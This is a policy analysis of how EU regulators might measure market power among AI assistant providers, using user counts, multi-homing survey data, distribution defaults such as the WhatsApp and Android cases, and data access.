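*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested before SB 53 became law, distinguishes thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of training (such as compute), the model (such as its benchmark results) and the model's impact (such as its number of users). Under this classification, the two states combine training cost with the developer's size, while the DMA combines the developer's size with impact. The report recommends choosing a threshold that suits the policy's aim and, when a measure stops working, replacing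 it instead of only adjusting the number.

### Reach in Annex XIII

The AI Act's compute threshold ignores market position completely. Anthropic falls well short of Germany's test, yet its leading models are almost certainly in the stricter tier. Market position can matter only when the Commission designates a model individually, using the criteria in Annex XIII, the first three of which are reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*:

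- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used for training, or related measures such as its cost, duration and energy consumption;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the Act presumes if the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
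- the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no figure.

The DMA also uses the figure of 10,000 business users, but it counts only those active during the year. Annex XIII counts businesses registered for access to a model, even if they never used it. Passing 10,000 meets only one criterion, and the Commission must still make "an overall assessment", according to the AI Act Service Desk text of Recital 111.

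In one respect, Annex XIII measures business dependence on models better than the DMA does. It counts a travel site that builds on OpenAI's model once the site registers, whereas the DMA's rules for cloud computing would probably miss it. The AI Act therefore contains a usable count of the firms that build on a model, even though it is a safety law.

This count will rarely matter for the leading models, which are in the tier because of their compute. It could matter for a small, cheap model that thousands of companies use for customer service. It is uncertain whether the Commission could designate such a model on reach alone. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact", and a European Commission explanation of the rules treats a significant impact on the market as a separate reason for designation. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities"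 of general-purpose models, so a provider could argue in court that a weak model cannot pose a systemic risk, however many people use it. The Commission's guidelines partly support that reading, since they let a provider rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that the Commission can take reach into account. Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that slants its answers on a political question may barely affect any one user, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use it. This could happen without an advanced model or a malicious user. The researchers think reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that its risks "are almost certainly materialising right now".

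Bias can do this harm even if users are free to leave, so it is not a sign of market power. Only some of the duties in the stricter tier would address bias. Providers could include it in their risk assessments, but other duties, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, would not reduce it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a reach criterion would burden more companies, stretch the regulator's expertise and be politically contentious.

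The paper also proposes a way to count a model's users. Each company that offers access to the model would report how many people in the EU had sent it more than a set number of requests that month, and the regulator would add up the figures. The minimum should be above one request, so that people who try a chatbot once are not counted. Companies could count registered users directly and use internet addresses for the rest, although one person may have several addresses. An API customer may be a single researcher or an app with a million users, so the company that runs the app would report its users separately. Some people would be counted twice, but the paper predicts that the effect would be negligible.

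Röttger and colleagues suggest that companies should have to report once they have thousands of users, and that a model's reach should become relevant to systemic risk once it has millions. Millions of end users is a much harder threshold to reach than 10,000 registered businesses. The numbers are provisional because regulators do not yet know how many people use each model. Röttger and colleagues therefore want reporting to begin several months before the Commission sets the final thresholds. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to require such reports.

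They reject public indicators such as downloads, online mentions and search volume because these measure popularity instead of use and are easy to manipulate. They reject surveys because most people do not know which model they are using. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may have used several models in a month without noticing. This complicates the AI Act, which has to attach its duties to a particular model, but it also shows why a model's user count is a poor guide to market power. When OpenAI replaces one model with another, the old model's count falls to zero and the new one's starts to rise, although the same people are still using ChatGPT.

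## User base as an indicator

User base is the only one of the four indicators with a threshold in the DMA. But a large audience gives a company power over other businesses only under certain conditions, which a chatbot does not always meet.

### From users to power

A booking site's power over hotels comes from the travellers whom hotels want and cannot reach any other way. Hotels pay the site commission because many travellers book there and some look nowhere else. A hotel that left would lose those travellers, so it will usually accept a higher commission. If every traveller also checked a rival site, the hotel could leave and lose very little, however many users the first site had.

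Much chatbot use, such as asking ChatGPT to shorten an email or explain a spreadsheet formula, involves no business trying to reach the user. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 38% of employed adults said they used chatbots for tasks at work, while 13% of all adults used them to get news. A provider with fifty million European users who only wanted help with emails would pass the DMA's end-user threshold but have no power over other businesses.

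Searches are different because businesses can have an interest in how ChatGPT answers them, even if they have no contract with OpenAI. A person who asks which washing machine to buy is a potential customer for shops and manufacturers, and the answer may draw on reviews whose publishers want readers.

Advertising makes every user valuable to businesses, including those who only want an email shortened. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, OpenAI announced in summer 2026 that advertisers could place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had used OpenAI's ad platform by 21 October, when it covered 89 countries. OpenAI shows ads only on its Free and Go plans, and in May they reached an average of 17% of daily users, according to the blog sensemaker.

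Advertisers can buy space from several companies at once, so they depend on ChatGPT only if its users are hard to find elsewhere. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95% overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's. If that means 95% of ChatGPT's users also use Google, an advertiser unhappy with OpenAI's prices could reach nearly all of them through Google.

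Hosting a business's app ties that business more closely to the AI provider. A business that offers an app inside ChatGPT has to follow OpenAI's rules, and may have to rebuild the app when those rules change. How much that matters still depends on how many customers the business reaches through the app.

Dependence is strongest when an agent makes the purchase. Someone who reads ChatGPT's suggestions for running shoes can still check Google or walk into a shop. If an agent chooses the shop and pays, its user may never compare the alternatives. A shop the agent doesn't choose loses the sale even if the customer has three other assistants on their phone.

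### How many people use the main assistants

The EU publishes an official user figure for only one of the main assistants, ChatGPT, and it covers only the search function. According to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026), the monthly average rose by 32%, from 120.4 million to 159.1 million users, between OpenAI's October 2025 report and its next one, published in late April 2026. Growth slowed to 17% in the following half-year.

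For comparison, Google reports 364 million monthly EU users for Search and Microsoft reports 119 million for Bing (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The Commission publishes these numbers as the companies supply them and does not vouch for their methods. A large user count does not by itself make a service an important gateway. In February 2024, in the same round as its decision on Edge, the Commission decided that Bing was not an important gateway although it had passed the thresholds.

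Worldwide user figures come from the companies or from analytics firms, and they measure different things. For example, OpenAI counts weekly users and Google counts monthly users. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates, which are the easiest to compare because one analytics firm made them all.

| Service | Users | Period | Who counted |
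|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, worldwide | 1.2 billion a week | November 2026 | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, worldwide | More than 1.1 billion a month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
| ChatGPT search, EU | 185.6 million a month | Average for April to September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini app, worldwide | 1 billion a month | October 2026 | Google |
| Gemini, worldwide | 662 million a month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |
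| Claude, worldwide | 245 million a month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower |

In its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Google reported 950 million monthly Gemini users in July, 288 million more than Sensor Tower's estimate for May. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's own count grew by 350 million in a year, or about 29 million a month. At that rate, two months of growth would explain only about a fifth of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from different definitions of a user.

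OpenAI's count can include the same person more than once. In a September 2025 study, OpenAI researchers explained that the company identified signed-in users by their accounts and everyone else by cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. Someone with two accounts counts twice, and someone who deletes their cookies and returns may too. Radar Digital notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and that nobody has a reliable estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents.

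### Do people use more than one assistant?

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US adult users of AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the population of AI users. In the previous month, 86% had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% must have used both. A business could therefore have found at least 73% of ChatGPT's users on Gemini.

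A broader survey suggests less overlap. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of US adults said they had ever used ChatGPT and 24% said they had used Gemini. Even if every Gemini user also used ChatGPT, only about 55% of ChatGPT's users would use both. Gemini grew between February, when Pew ran its survey, and June. Zou also recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, who probably try more software than most people, so Pew's figures are a safer guide to the general public. Enthusiasts use even more assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of technically minded users, found that 170 active users used an average of 2.83 platforms each, and only 17.6% used just one.

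User numbers are a weaker indicator of power when people use several assistants (multi-homing), because each assistant's count is inflated and businesses have other ways to reach the same people. If 100 million Europeans all used ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, all three would pass the DMA's threshold of 45 million, although a business could reach everyone through any one of them. If the same people were split evenly among the three and each used only one, each assistant would have about 33 million users and none would pass, although each would be the only assistant through which a business could reach its users.

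However, although four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, only about 43% named different main assistants for different kinds of task. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%, a much wider gap than in monthly use. A person who does all their shopping with ChatGPT and occasionally writes code with Claude counts as a user of both, but a shoe shop can reach them only through ChatGPT. Regulators should therefore ask which assistants people use for the tasks that matter to the business in question.

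Light users may be the hardest for businesses to reach through other platforms. PYMNTS (2026) found that heavy users test several platforms, while light users tend to settle on one. This supports the Commission's answer to ByteDance in the TikTok appeal, that some groups of users can be locked in even if most use several platforms. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of web-browsing records from 45,386 households, also supports this view. When households gained access to ChatGPT's search function, conventional searches fell among those that had searched little before, with no detectable change overall. The results were consistent with ChatGPT replacing some product-related searches, which matter most to shops.

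Multi-homing may also be temporary. Among the 45 Claude users in *Beyond Benchmarks*, those who used more models tended to be less satisfied with Claude. The paper suggests they may still have been looking for something better. If so, some will later settle on one assistant. The sample is too small to rely on, and neither Zou nor Pew followed the same people over time.

### Switching without leaving

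There is less evidence on switching. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that 14 people had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT. In late February 2026, millions of people moved towards Claude in the QuitGPT campaign, a protest against OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. The number of active ChatGPT users nonetheless stayed roughly flat, according to Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor quoted in the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026). McCarthy attributes this to the publicity, which he says brought new people to AI assistants generally.

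The flat monthly count could also hide people who moved most of their work to Claude but kept asking ChatGPT an occasional question, because it still counts them as ChatGPT users. It would miss much of a real loss of power, just as it would miss growing dependence among existing users.

Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) describes a study in which McCarthy and three colleagues tracked mobile apps from May 2023 to December 2025. They found that every major model release coincided with growth across the whole market, and they put ChatGPT's share at about 79%. Sensor Tower put it at 46.4% in May 2026. Much of the difference may come from the method, since the report leaves out sales to businesses and API use.

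*ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* (Mehta, 2026) describes Sensor Tower's figures as users migrating between assistants. But dividing each assistant's users by its share gives about 2.4 billion every time, which suggests that Sensor Tower added up every assistant's users, counting a person who uses three assistants three times. ChatGPT's share could then fall because its users also started using Gemini or Claude. This difference matters to a regulator because people who add a rival give businesses another way to reach them, while people who leave stop being ChatGPT customers altogether.

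### What a user count leaves out

A count of an assistant's users excludes people who use its model only through other companies' products. Google's customers sent and received nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API in October 2026, up from about 22 billion in July. A traveller who gets an answer from an airline's chatbot built on Gemini may add to that total without using the Gemini app. Google has some power over the airline, but the airline controls access to the traveller.

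Agents make the number of users a less reliable measure of use, because one person can start a large amount of work and leave an agent to do it. In December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots, an agent that runs continuously, to people on its Plus plan (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Someone whose agent contacts forty shops overnight counts as one user, as does someone who asks a single question about the weather. If agents came to make most purchases, an assistant with 20 million users who shopped through it could matter more to shops than one with 100 million who only chatted.

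User counts also hide heavy use by a small group. About one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for it, so the count consists mostly of people who don't pay. Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of Zou's respondents, but for 33% of those who used AI for coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%. A company that sells tools to programmers might therefore care almost as much about Claude as about ChatGPT, although ChatGPT has more than four times as many users.

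### Other ways to measure use

Time spent, queries, tokens and referrals (visits that an assistant sends to websites) would each correct some of these faults and introduce others.

| Measure | What it captures | What distorts it | Who could audit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | How much people rely on an assistant | A better assistant may finish sooner, and agents take up little of a person's time | Firms that track panels of volunteers |
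| Queries | Heavy use, and comparison with search engines | The provider decides which requests count as searches | A regulator with access to the provider's logs |
| Tokens | API customers and agents | Long answers, hidden reasoning and repeated reading of the same text | A regulator, from billing records |
| Referrals | How many visitors businesses receive | Answers and purchases that need no visit | Website owners, and researchers with browsing data |

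Time spent is the weakest measure for this purpose. It suits social networks, which sell their users' attention, but a chatbot that gives the right answer in ten seconds may have more influence over what someone buys than one that needs ten minutes. Third-party measurement is also incomplete. Graphite's *Five Percent*, which uses data from the analytics firm Similarweb, estimates that 83% of AI use worldwide takes place in mobile apps, so website figures alone miss most of it.

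Query counts are more informative because they include each occasion on which someone needs an answer, but definitions vary. Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled about 20% as many search-type queries as Google, according to 金融界's *OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿* (2026). Graphite had already put ChatGPT at 20% of all search-related traffic worldwide in 2025. That would leave Google with at most 80%, so ChatGPT would have at least 25% as much traffic as Google, which is more than OpenAI's later figure. A regulator could settle such differences by fixing one definition of a search and checking a random sample of logged queries against it, with personal details removed.

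Token counts are easy to verify because providers charge by the token, but they are a weak measure of power. An agent that rereads a long document at every step can use thousands of times as many tokens as a shopper who asks for a recommendation. Public totals can also mislead. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) revisits research that used public prices and token totals from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Four of the earlier research's main findings changed when the paper used records of individual users' spending.

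Referrals are the closest measure to the DMA's gateway criterion because they show how many people reach a business through the assistant. They are also the easiest to check from outside, since a website can usually see where its visitors came from and a regulator can compare those records with the provider's. The study of 45,386 households defined referrals the same way for ChatGPT and Google, as a regulator would need to do. To judge dependence, the regulator would also have to ask how many of these visitors the business could have reached through another service.

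Referrals will become a less useful measure if assistants complete more purchases themselves, because a shop might then receive fewer visitors from ChatGPT each year while depending on it more. Counting orders placed through the assistant would capture those purchases, and the provider's figures could be checked against the shop's and the payment company's records.

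## Distribution integration as an indicator

A user count shows how many people use an assistant but not how they came to use it. Someone who holds down the home button on an Android phone to ask about a photo reaches Google's Gemini without having chosen it. To get the same question, a rival has to persuade that person to install another app and open it every time. The company that controls the button can keep its lead even if the rival gives better answers.

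### Four ways to use an entry point

An entry point is a place where people can open an assistant, such as a home button, a search box or a messaging app. The owner of an entry point can favour its own assistant in four ways.

The simplest form of distribution integration is to preinstall an assistant and make it the default, so it opens when the user presses a button or speaks. This works because many people leave their settings alone, even though they could install another assistant in a minute.

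Reserving device functions does more damage to rivals. As Scott Morton (2026) explains in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, an assistant needs to be easy to call up, see what the user is doing, act inside other apps and use the phone's processing power. A rival without these functions is a worse product, and its developer can't fix that by training a better model.

A company can also put its assistant inside a service that people already use, as Microsoft did with Copilot in Office. It doesn't need to control the device to do this. Finally, it can refuse to let rivals into that service, which also affects people who had already chosen a rival there. Meta put its own assistant in WhatsApp and refused to let rivals in.

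### The WhatsApp case

Companies connect their own systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. AI developers used it as online travel agents did. Ribera (2026) recalled in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025).

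On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business interface starting 15 January 2026. Businesses could still use AI for customer service. BGR's *50M People Use ChatGPT On WhatsApp* notes that chatbots had put an extra burden on WhatsApp's systems, but the ban also left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on the app.

The European Commission opened its abuse investigation on 4 December and sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026. Italy's competition authority had already forced Meta to suspend the ban there, and Meta began charging rivals in Italy about €0.057 a message on 16 February, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*. On 4 March Meta announced paid access in the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Dataconomy reports fees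 of €0.0490 to €0.1323 a message, depending on the country.

At those rates, a developer whose assistant sent a user ten messages a day would owe Meta about €15 to €40 a month for that user. Most people use ChatGPT without paying, so few developers could recover the cost. On 15 April the Commission told Meta that the fee was "in effect equivalent" to the ban, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Meta then offered a free month, and it has not charged AI developers in the area since 13 May, according to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026).

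On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the free access to WhatsApp that rivals had before October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta had five working days to comply, and the order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. The Commission found that Meta appeared to hold a dominant position in consumer messaging and to be abusing it, and that the harm might be irreparable by the time of a final decision. Its only other use of interim measures since 2004 was against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019.

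Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". That complaint has become somewhat stronger since 1 October, when Meta resumed charging ordinary businesses for the same type of message. In the European Economic Area, a travel agent now pays for replies that OpenAI can send for free.

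Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. In the decision, which it published in full in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fees restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The law firm Steptoe points out that the EU's courts suspended the Commission's 2001 interim measures against IMS Health within months because they doubted both the legal case and the harm.

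Smaller rivals probably need WhatsApp more than large ones do. ChatGPT's search function kept growing quickly in the EU in the six months to March 2026, although the WhatsApp ban took effect during that time. A small developer without a well-known app has fewer other ways to find users. Steptoe explains that a first refusal of access is generally an abuse only if rivals cannot do without it, but that withdrawing access already granted can meet the test more easily. A company that never opens its service to rivals therefore runs less legal risk than one that opens it and later withdraws access.

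WhatsApp was already a designated service under the DMA, but none of the Act's duties covered the case. Article 7 requires Meta to open WhatsApp to rival messaging services, and the duty to share functions with rivals applies only to operating systems and virtual assistants. An indicator of distribution integration would have flagged WhatsApp without giving the Commission a rule to enforce. Outside the European Economic Area, Meta admits rival assistants only where the law requires it, which in October 2026 meant Brazil, for a fee, and Türkiye, free of charge.

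### Opening Android to rival assistants

Android users could install a rival assistant, but Google reserved for Gemini many of the functions that make an assistant useful. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a decision setting out how Google must open 11 of them. According to the Commission, about 60% of Europe's mobile users have an Android device.

| Group | Functions that Google must open | What a rival could then do |
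|---|---|---|
| Calling up the assistant | Home button; voice activation | Answer a spoken request while the screen is off |
| Context | Data that apps store on the phone; personalised suggestions; live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Show a flight number when a friend asks about it |
| Actions | Tasks inside apps; operating apps in the background; phone settings | Order the groceries on a shopping list |
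| Resources | AI models already on the phone; the rival's own on-device models; running in the background | Summarise a text without an internet connection |

Only the default assistant could search the central store of app data, and Google allowed only one default at a time, as Scott Morton explains. A rival could therefore get this access only by replacing Gemini, so changing the default did not help users who wanted two assistants. The decision forbids Google to make access conditional on being the default, so someone could use one assistant for shopping and another for work. This also protects businesses, which can reach a person through either assistant.

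Google must provide access free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own, and offer rivals any new version of these functions as soon as its own services get it. Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027, and voice activation for several assistants at once is due a year later. The Commission's April draft had set January 2027 for many of the changes.

Google may also require certification for five functions, including operating other apps and reading the data they store. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that these functions are among the most valuable to rivals, and that Google will help decide who qualifies under vague standards, such as being "adequately hardened" against the risks of agents. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper must not choose who benefits. The Google decision does limit the company's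 discretion, since independent certifiers also take part and each application must receive an answer within four weeks. Some screening seems reasonable for software that can operate a banking app, but regulators should count a function as open only when rivals have obtained certification.

The decision does not stop phone makers from preinstalling an assistant, making it the default or selling that position. From August 2027, rivals should be able to match what Gemini can do on a phone, but Gemini may still be the assistant people find when they first switch the phone on.

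### Apple's dispute over Siri

On 8 June 2026, Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant that uses Google's Gemini models. The same day, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it with that year's software. EU users would get it on Macs and on Apple's headset, whose operating systems are not designated under the DMA.

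Apple argued that the Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to give any assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Apple had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to manage rivals' access to the functions Siri AI uses. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Apple planned to introduce its solution gradually over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, which the Commission cannot grant, and that the DMA does not stop companies from launching new products.

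The two sides appear to agree that rivals would not have had full access for up to 18 months. If Siri AI had launched first, iPhone users would have had that long to get used to it, which is the advantage the DMA aims to prevent. Keeping Siri AI out of the EU avoids that advantage but brings rivals no closer to the same functions, because Apple has to share only what its own services can use.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen discussed the matter with Apple chief executive Tim Cook on 30 June. The disagreement was still public in August, when the Commission published its own account of the delay, according to Lefebvre (2026) in *Siri AI en Europe*.

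### The case for integration

A company that builds both the phone and the assistant can process personal data on the device, which is faster, works offline and keeps the data out of the cloud. Users also know whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. An assistant that can read messages and operate other apps could do a lot of damage if it made a mistake or an attacker tricked it. Exclusive functions reward the company that paid to develop them, but the DMA makes gatekeepers share them free of charge.

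The main reply is that the DMA lets Google build Gemini as deeply into Android as it likes, provided that rivals get equally effective access. The Act also permits measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the system's integrity. Scott Morton adds that people are asking assistants to read their emails and check their bank balances, and that Apple could set standards for rivals. She also says that Apple has already let Google offer AI services to iPhone users, and concludes that Apple's privacy argument fails.

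That conclusion goes too far, because Apple says it will use Gemini's parameters to run Siri AI and then discard the personal data. Google would therefore supply a model without getting the phone's data, whereas a rival assistant would receive the data directly. Scott Morton's point about standards is stronger, because the Android decision already lets Google screen rivals for the most sensitive functions. Security is a good reason to check an assistant before it can operate a banking app, but a weak reason to stop it from answering when someone presses the home button.

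Siri's absence from European iPhones shows that duties to share can delay products. Scott Morton thinks Apple may lose market share in Europe if Android phones offer several good assistants. This competitive pressure on Apple may take a while to build, because the Android changes are not due until August 2027.

### What defaults do in web search

The best evidence on defaults comes from web search. In the US case against Google, the court found that Google paid Apple about 36% of search revenue to be the default on Apple's devices. Scott Morton puts these payments at more than $20 billion a year, so Google evidently valued the position highly. The court also found that Bing handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. That figure overstates the effect of being the default, because people who dislike Microsoft's choices have probably already moved to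 another browser.

A field experiment avoids this problem by changing the conditions for comparable users. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports one with desktop users in the United States. When the researchers required some Google users to choose a search engine actively, Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. They paid others to use Bing for two weeks, and 33% of those who accepted preferred to keep using it. They changed some users' default from Google to Bing, and many did not switch back. Using a model based on the results, they estimated that correcting people's beliefs about quality and removing the obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points.

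These results suggest that people stay with Google largely because they believe it is better or never think about it, and only in small part because switching takes effort. A screen that asks them to choose changes little, but using a rival for a while can change their minds.

The results on inattention probably carry over to simple requests to an AI assistant, such as setting a timer or checking a fact, but three differences limit the comparison with search. First, an assistant that remembers past conversations becomes harder to leave as they accumulate, so a default could have a more lasting effect. Second, an assistant is less useful without access to a phone's functions, while a search engine works about equally well from any browser, so no experiment on search defaults measures the effect of this access. Third, many people already prefer ChatGPT, which is not the default on any major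 phone system, so a choice screen for assistants might help ChatGPT more than a small European rival.

### Have bundled assistants gained users?

The record of bundled assistants is mixed. Microsoft has put Copilot into Windows and Office, but only a small share of its Microsoft 365 customers had subscribed to it by early 2026. Gemini has grown much faster, from the 750 million monthly users Google announced in February to 1 billion in October. Its presence on Android probably contributed, but people also sought it out. Traffic to its website was up 28% in December 2025, while ChatGPT's was down about 6%, according to Similarweb figures in Fortune (2026). Visiting a website usually takes more effort than pressing a button on a phone, so better models and publicity probably mattered too.

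Placement may do more to get people to try an assistant than to make them rely on it. In Zou's survey, about a third of the people who had used Gemini in the previous month named it as their main assistant, compared with about two thirds for ChatGPT. This is consistent with many people using Gemini because of its placement, but the survey did not cover how they reached it.

### Measuring integration

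A regulator could turn distribution integration into three numbers, each calculated for the EU.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preset share | Devices on which the assistant comes preinstalled or set as the default, divided by all devices of that type | Includes devices whose owners never use the assistant |
| Owned-entry share | Sessions that start from an entry point the provider controls, divided by all the assistant's sessions | Some people would choose the assistant anyway |
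| Closed functions | Functions that the provider's assistant can use and rivals cannot, divided by all the functions it uses | Treats a minor setting and access to the screen as equally important |

The measure should cover only places that people visit for another reason, such as a phone's home screen, a search page or a messaging app. If the assistant's own app and website counted as owned entry points, every assistant would score close to 100%. The measure should also cover entry points that a provider controls by contract without owning them, as Google did when it paid to be the default search engine on the iPhone.

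No single number is enough. Edge comes preinstalled on Windows, so it would have a high preset share, yet it avoided designation partly because few people used it. A high owned-entry share is better evidence, especially if the assistant is much less popular elsewhere. Suppose 50% of people use an assistant on phones where it is the default and 20% use it on phones where they have to install it. The default probably explains only part of that 30-point gap, because people who buy different phones also differ in other ways. A regulator could estimate the effect more accurately by having a phone maker give a random sample of new customers a different default, then checking which assistant they use six months later.

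The count of closed functions is the easiest measure to verify, since developers can test what their assistant can do. The regulator could start from the list of 11 Android functions and give extra weight to those that let an assistant see the screen or act in apps. A function should also count as closed if its price makes using it unprofitable, as with Meta's fees on WhatsApp. The measures still miss products that a company holds back. Siri AI is not available on iPhones in the EU, so all three would show nothing for it there, although Apple still controls the phone's entry points.

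Under the Apple-Google deal, Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini, far less than Google pays Apple for search. Scott Morton notes that Google could raise its search payments enough to cancel out the AI payment, so the price is weak evidence of who is paying for access to whom. She wants a separate investigation, because the deal could close the iPhone to other AI providers and the Android decision does not cover it. A regulator could count Siri AI towards Apple's preset share and record separately that it runs on Google's model.

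Most of the companies with the highest scores would already be gatekeepers. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta own the phone operating systems, office software and messaging apps in which assistants appear. For them, the indicator is more useful for deciding which products need new duties than which companies to designate. It could, for example, support designating Gemini as a virtual assistant in its own right, since vertical integration is a factor in the DMA's qualitative route, as it is in Germany's Section 19a.

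OpenAI would score low. It offers a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, but it owns neither a major phone operating system nor an app store, and it depends on Google, Apple and Meta for access to their users. It also cannot keep people from reaching Gemini. But if people start their shopping in ChatGPT, OpenAI will control an entry point to other companies' shops and apps, and none of the three numbers would measure that control.

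## Access to data as an indicator

When people reach an assistant through a preset button, their questions, corrections and abandoned conversations give the provider data that can help it improve the product and attract more people. Whether this gives the provider lasting power depends on the kind of data and on whether rivals can get equivalent data.

### Five kinds of data

| Kind of data | Who has it | Whether rivals can get it |
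|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who can copy websites on a large scale | Mostly yes, except from sites that block them |
| Licensed content, such as news archives | Developers that pay the owners | Yes, if they can afford it and the licence is not exclusive |
| Search queries and clicks | Google above all, then Microsoft's Bing | In the EU, rivals are due to be able to buy some of Google's from January 2027 |
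| Conversations and feedback | The provider of each assistant | Not directly, but paid raters and synthetic data can replace some of it |
| Personal data from other services, such as email | Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta | Only with each person's permission |

Public web text is the easiest kind of data to copy, and a non-profit, Common Crawl, gives away a large archive of it. Google may still have an advantage because publishers need its search engine and lose much less by blocking a smaller developer. According to the European Commission, one issue in the abuse case over AI search summaries is that publishers cannot stop Google from using their content without losing access to Google Search.

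Content owners usually gain by licensing their content to more than one buyer. Reddit, for example, has licensed its users' posts to both Google and OpenAI. The main barrier to access is money, which the financial thresholds already measure.

A provider can train on many people's conversations to improve the product for everyone, or remember one person's conversations to give that person better answers. Rivals can copy the second advantage more easily. Bendinelli (2025), in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*, points out that prompts and memories are mostly plain text. In December 2025, most chatbots let people export them, but none let people import them. Even with an import feature, a new provider would receive only one person's history, not the other conversations the old provider had trained on.

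Personal data from other services could help an assistant from the first day. Gemini, for instance, can draw on a person's Gmail account with their permission. A rival can ask for the same permission, and Bendinelli notes that most assistants connect to outside services through the same open protocol.

Providers also hold data that belongs to their business customers. The DMA bans gatekeepers from using business users' non-public data to compete with those users. The European Commission says this ban will apply fully to gatekeepers designated for cloud computing and may apply to gatekeepers' AI services.

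### When the feedback loop protects a leader

Yasar and colleagues based their forecast of entrenchment partly on a feedback loop in which more users produce more data, which improves the assistant and attracts more users. The loop protects a leader only if extra data still improves quality at the leader's scale and rivals have no substitute for that data. If either condition fails, a rival with far fewer users can offer a product that is almost as good.

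The invented figures below illustrate the first condition.

| Conversations the provider can learn from | Answers that users rate as good |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% |
| 1 million | 60% |
| 10 million | 75% |
| 100 million | 82% |
| 1 billion | 84% |

Each row has ten times as much data as the one above, but the gain shrinks from 20 percentage points to two. A leader with 10 million conversations is 15 points ahead of a rival with 1 million. After both grow a hundredfold, the leader still has ten times as much data, but its lead is only two points, which many users would not notice.

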